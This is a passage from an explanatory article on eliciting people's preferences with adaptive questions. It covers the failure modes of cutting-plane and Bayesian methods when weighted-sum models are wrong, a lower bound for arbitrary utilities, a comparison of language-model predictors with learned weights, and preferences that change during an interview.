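An adaptive cutting-plane method would not ask the second question after the first, because every weight up to 0.4 predicts the same answer. The program might instead test whether w is at least 0.2 by offering (0.9, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.5), and then whether it is at least 0.3 by offering (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.5). The person picks the more balanced flat each time, so the program concludes that w lies between 0.3 and 0.4. It would then recommend the flat with scores (0, 1) over the one with (0.4, 0.4) and certify a maximum regret of zero, although this is the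 worst possible recommendation for this person.

A posterior never becomes empty, so it gives no such warning. Wang and colleagues value its protection against mistaken answers, but this helps only if the person's true preference model is among the candidates. Suppose a program uses the logit model with β = 10 and a flat prior, and asks each of the two original questions 20 times. The person picks the balanced flat all 40 times. The posterior then concentrates around w = 0.5, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.43 to 0.57. At w = 0.5, the program predicts that the person would choose (1, 0) over (0.4, 0.4) about 73 percent of the time, although they refused it all 20 times.

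The posterior looks precise because Bayes' rule compares weight vectors only with one another. The evidence that they all fit badly is in the constant C, which the program divides out. A researcher can detect the poor fit by comparing C with its value under a richer model, or by checking the program's predictions against the answers. Someone with w = 0.5 would give these 40 answers less than once in 10²² attempts.

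Real preferences may depart from a weighted sum in similar ways. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence from moral psychology that people often combine features in more complicated ways. When choosing who should receive a kidney, for example, someone might give more weight to a patient's dependants if the patient is young.

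They also simulated people whose preferences did not fit a weighted sum, and estimated weights for them anyway. The simulations compared random questions with two adaptive methods, a Bayesian one and one related to the cutting-plane methods that asks about the pair closest to its current dividing line. When people followed if-then rules and there were few features, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. With many features, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead after 30 questions. If only a few pairs of features interacted, both adaptive methods could keep their advantage. Their advantage shrank when people relied on several features that were not available to the program. Adaptive questions are efficient because they rely on the model, so they help much less when the model is wrong.

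### The cost of assuming less

Zilberstein and colleagues' exponential lower bound for arbitrary monotone utilities shows that dropping the weighted sum entirely is not practical. Their proof uses options that score equally on half of the attributes and zero on the rest. There are 20 such options with six attributes, 924 with 12, and 184,756 with 20.

Suppose two people each have a private list of these options. Each person's utility is 1 for an option that is at least as good on every attribute as something on their list, and 0 otherwise. Every available option has a score vector of length 1, so it can be at least as good as a listed option on every attribute only if it is that option. Finding the option with the highest total utility therefore means finding one that is on both lists, if there is one. A classic result in communication theory shows that this takes, in the worst case, a number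 of bits proportional to the number of possible entries. A comparison query with three possible answers provides at most 1.6 bits, so the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

The bound shows that elicitation needs some structure, but not that the structure must be a weighted sum. A richer model could add a weight for every pair of attributes that might interact. With six attributes, this would add 15 weights, leaving 20 to learn instead of five. For an error of 0.05, the rough count of 22 questions would then rise to about 86. Many people would not answer that many, so a practical program would have to assume that most interactions are close to zero. A Bayesian method can include this assumption in its prior, and a cutting-plane method can limit the size of the interaction weights.

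### Language models as an alternative

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested an alternative that is not limited to weighted sums. Half of the 26 people who finished had written explanations for some of their choices. The researchers gave these explanations and the person's earlier answers to a language model, which predicted the person's answers to the ten test questions. In another version, the language model also received the learned weights and the prediction based on them. A gated version used only the weights when they predicted a difference of more than 0.1, and the language model otherwise.

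| Language model | Answers and explanations | With the learned weights added | Gated | Weighted sum alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% | 82.3% |

On 130 test questions from 13 people, the weighted sum did best with 107 correct predictions (82.3 percent), and the best language-model version was close behind with 103 (79.2 percent). The result also depends on the models and prompts, and a larger language model might do better. Still, the test suggests that the explanations did not reveal any large, obvious pattern that the weighted sum had missed.

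The people who wrote explanations were also easier to predict. For the other 13 finishers, the weighted sum was right only about 69 percent of the time. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that those who wrote explanations were more engaged and answered more consistently.

It is hard to tell how many of the remaining errors come from the model, because people sometimes answer the same question differently. Keswani and colleagues describe a kidney-allocation study by Boerstler and colleagues that repeated some comparisons over several sessions. On certain comparisons, participants departed from their own usual answer 10 to 18 percent of the time, so even a perfect model would predict only 82 to 90 percent of those answers correctly. If the heart-transplant participants were about as consistent, a weighted sum that predicts 80 percent of clear preferences has little room for improvement. Repeating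 some of the test questions would have shown how consistent they were.

### Preferences that form during the interview

Both approaches also assume that the weights exist before the first question and stay the same until the last. Keswani and colleagues cite many experiments in which people facing an unfamiliar kind of choice developed their preferences while choosing. In the kidney study, participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days, and many participants' weights changed considerably between sessions. Vayanos, McElfresh and colleagues (2020) note in *Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization* that the wording of a question can also influence answers.

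This differs from random error because early answers may correctly describe preferences that the person no longer has. Every point in a feasible set must still satisfy those answers, and a standard posterior counts them as much as recent ones. Suppose a flat-hunter's weight on commute is 0.75 for the first ten questions and 0.55 for the next ten. With a uniform prior and well-balanced questions under the logit model, the estimate would be about 0.65, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.56 to 0.74, which excludes both the old weight and the new one.

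Keswani and colleagues simulated people who changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions. It needed fewer than ten more questions to do so when people switched after ten questions to caring only about their most important feature. With ten features and a later change, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the 50-question interview, and sometimes did worse, because they kept choosing questions based on answers given before the change.

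A program can allow for changes in a person's preferences by giving old answers less influence. A Bayesian method can widen its posterior slightly before each new question, and a cutting-plane method can drop its oldest cuts. If the person's preferences are stable, either adjustment requires more questions to reach the same precision.

Practice questions could also help people settle on their preferences before the program records their answers. They would be especially useful for cutting-plane methods, in which early answers restrict everything that follows. But they lengthen the interview, and the people who left the heart-transplant study did so after about eight questions. Practice may be unnecessary in short interviews about concrete options. Johnston and colleagues found no sign that the robust method's advantage depended on whether its questions came first or second, although their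 test could have missed a small effect.
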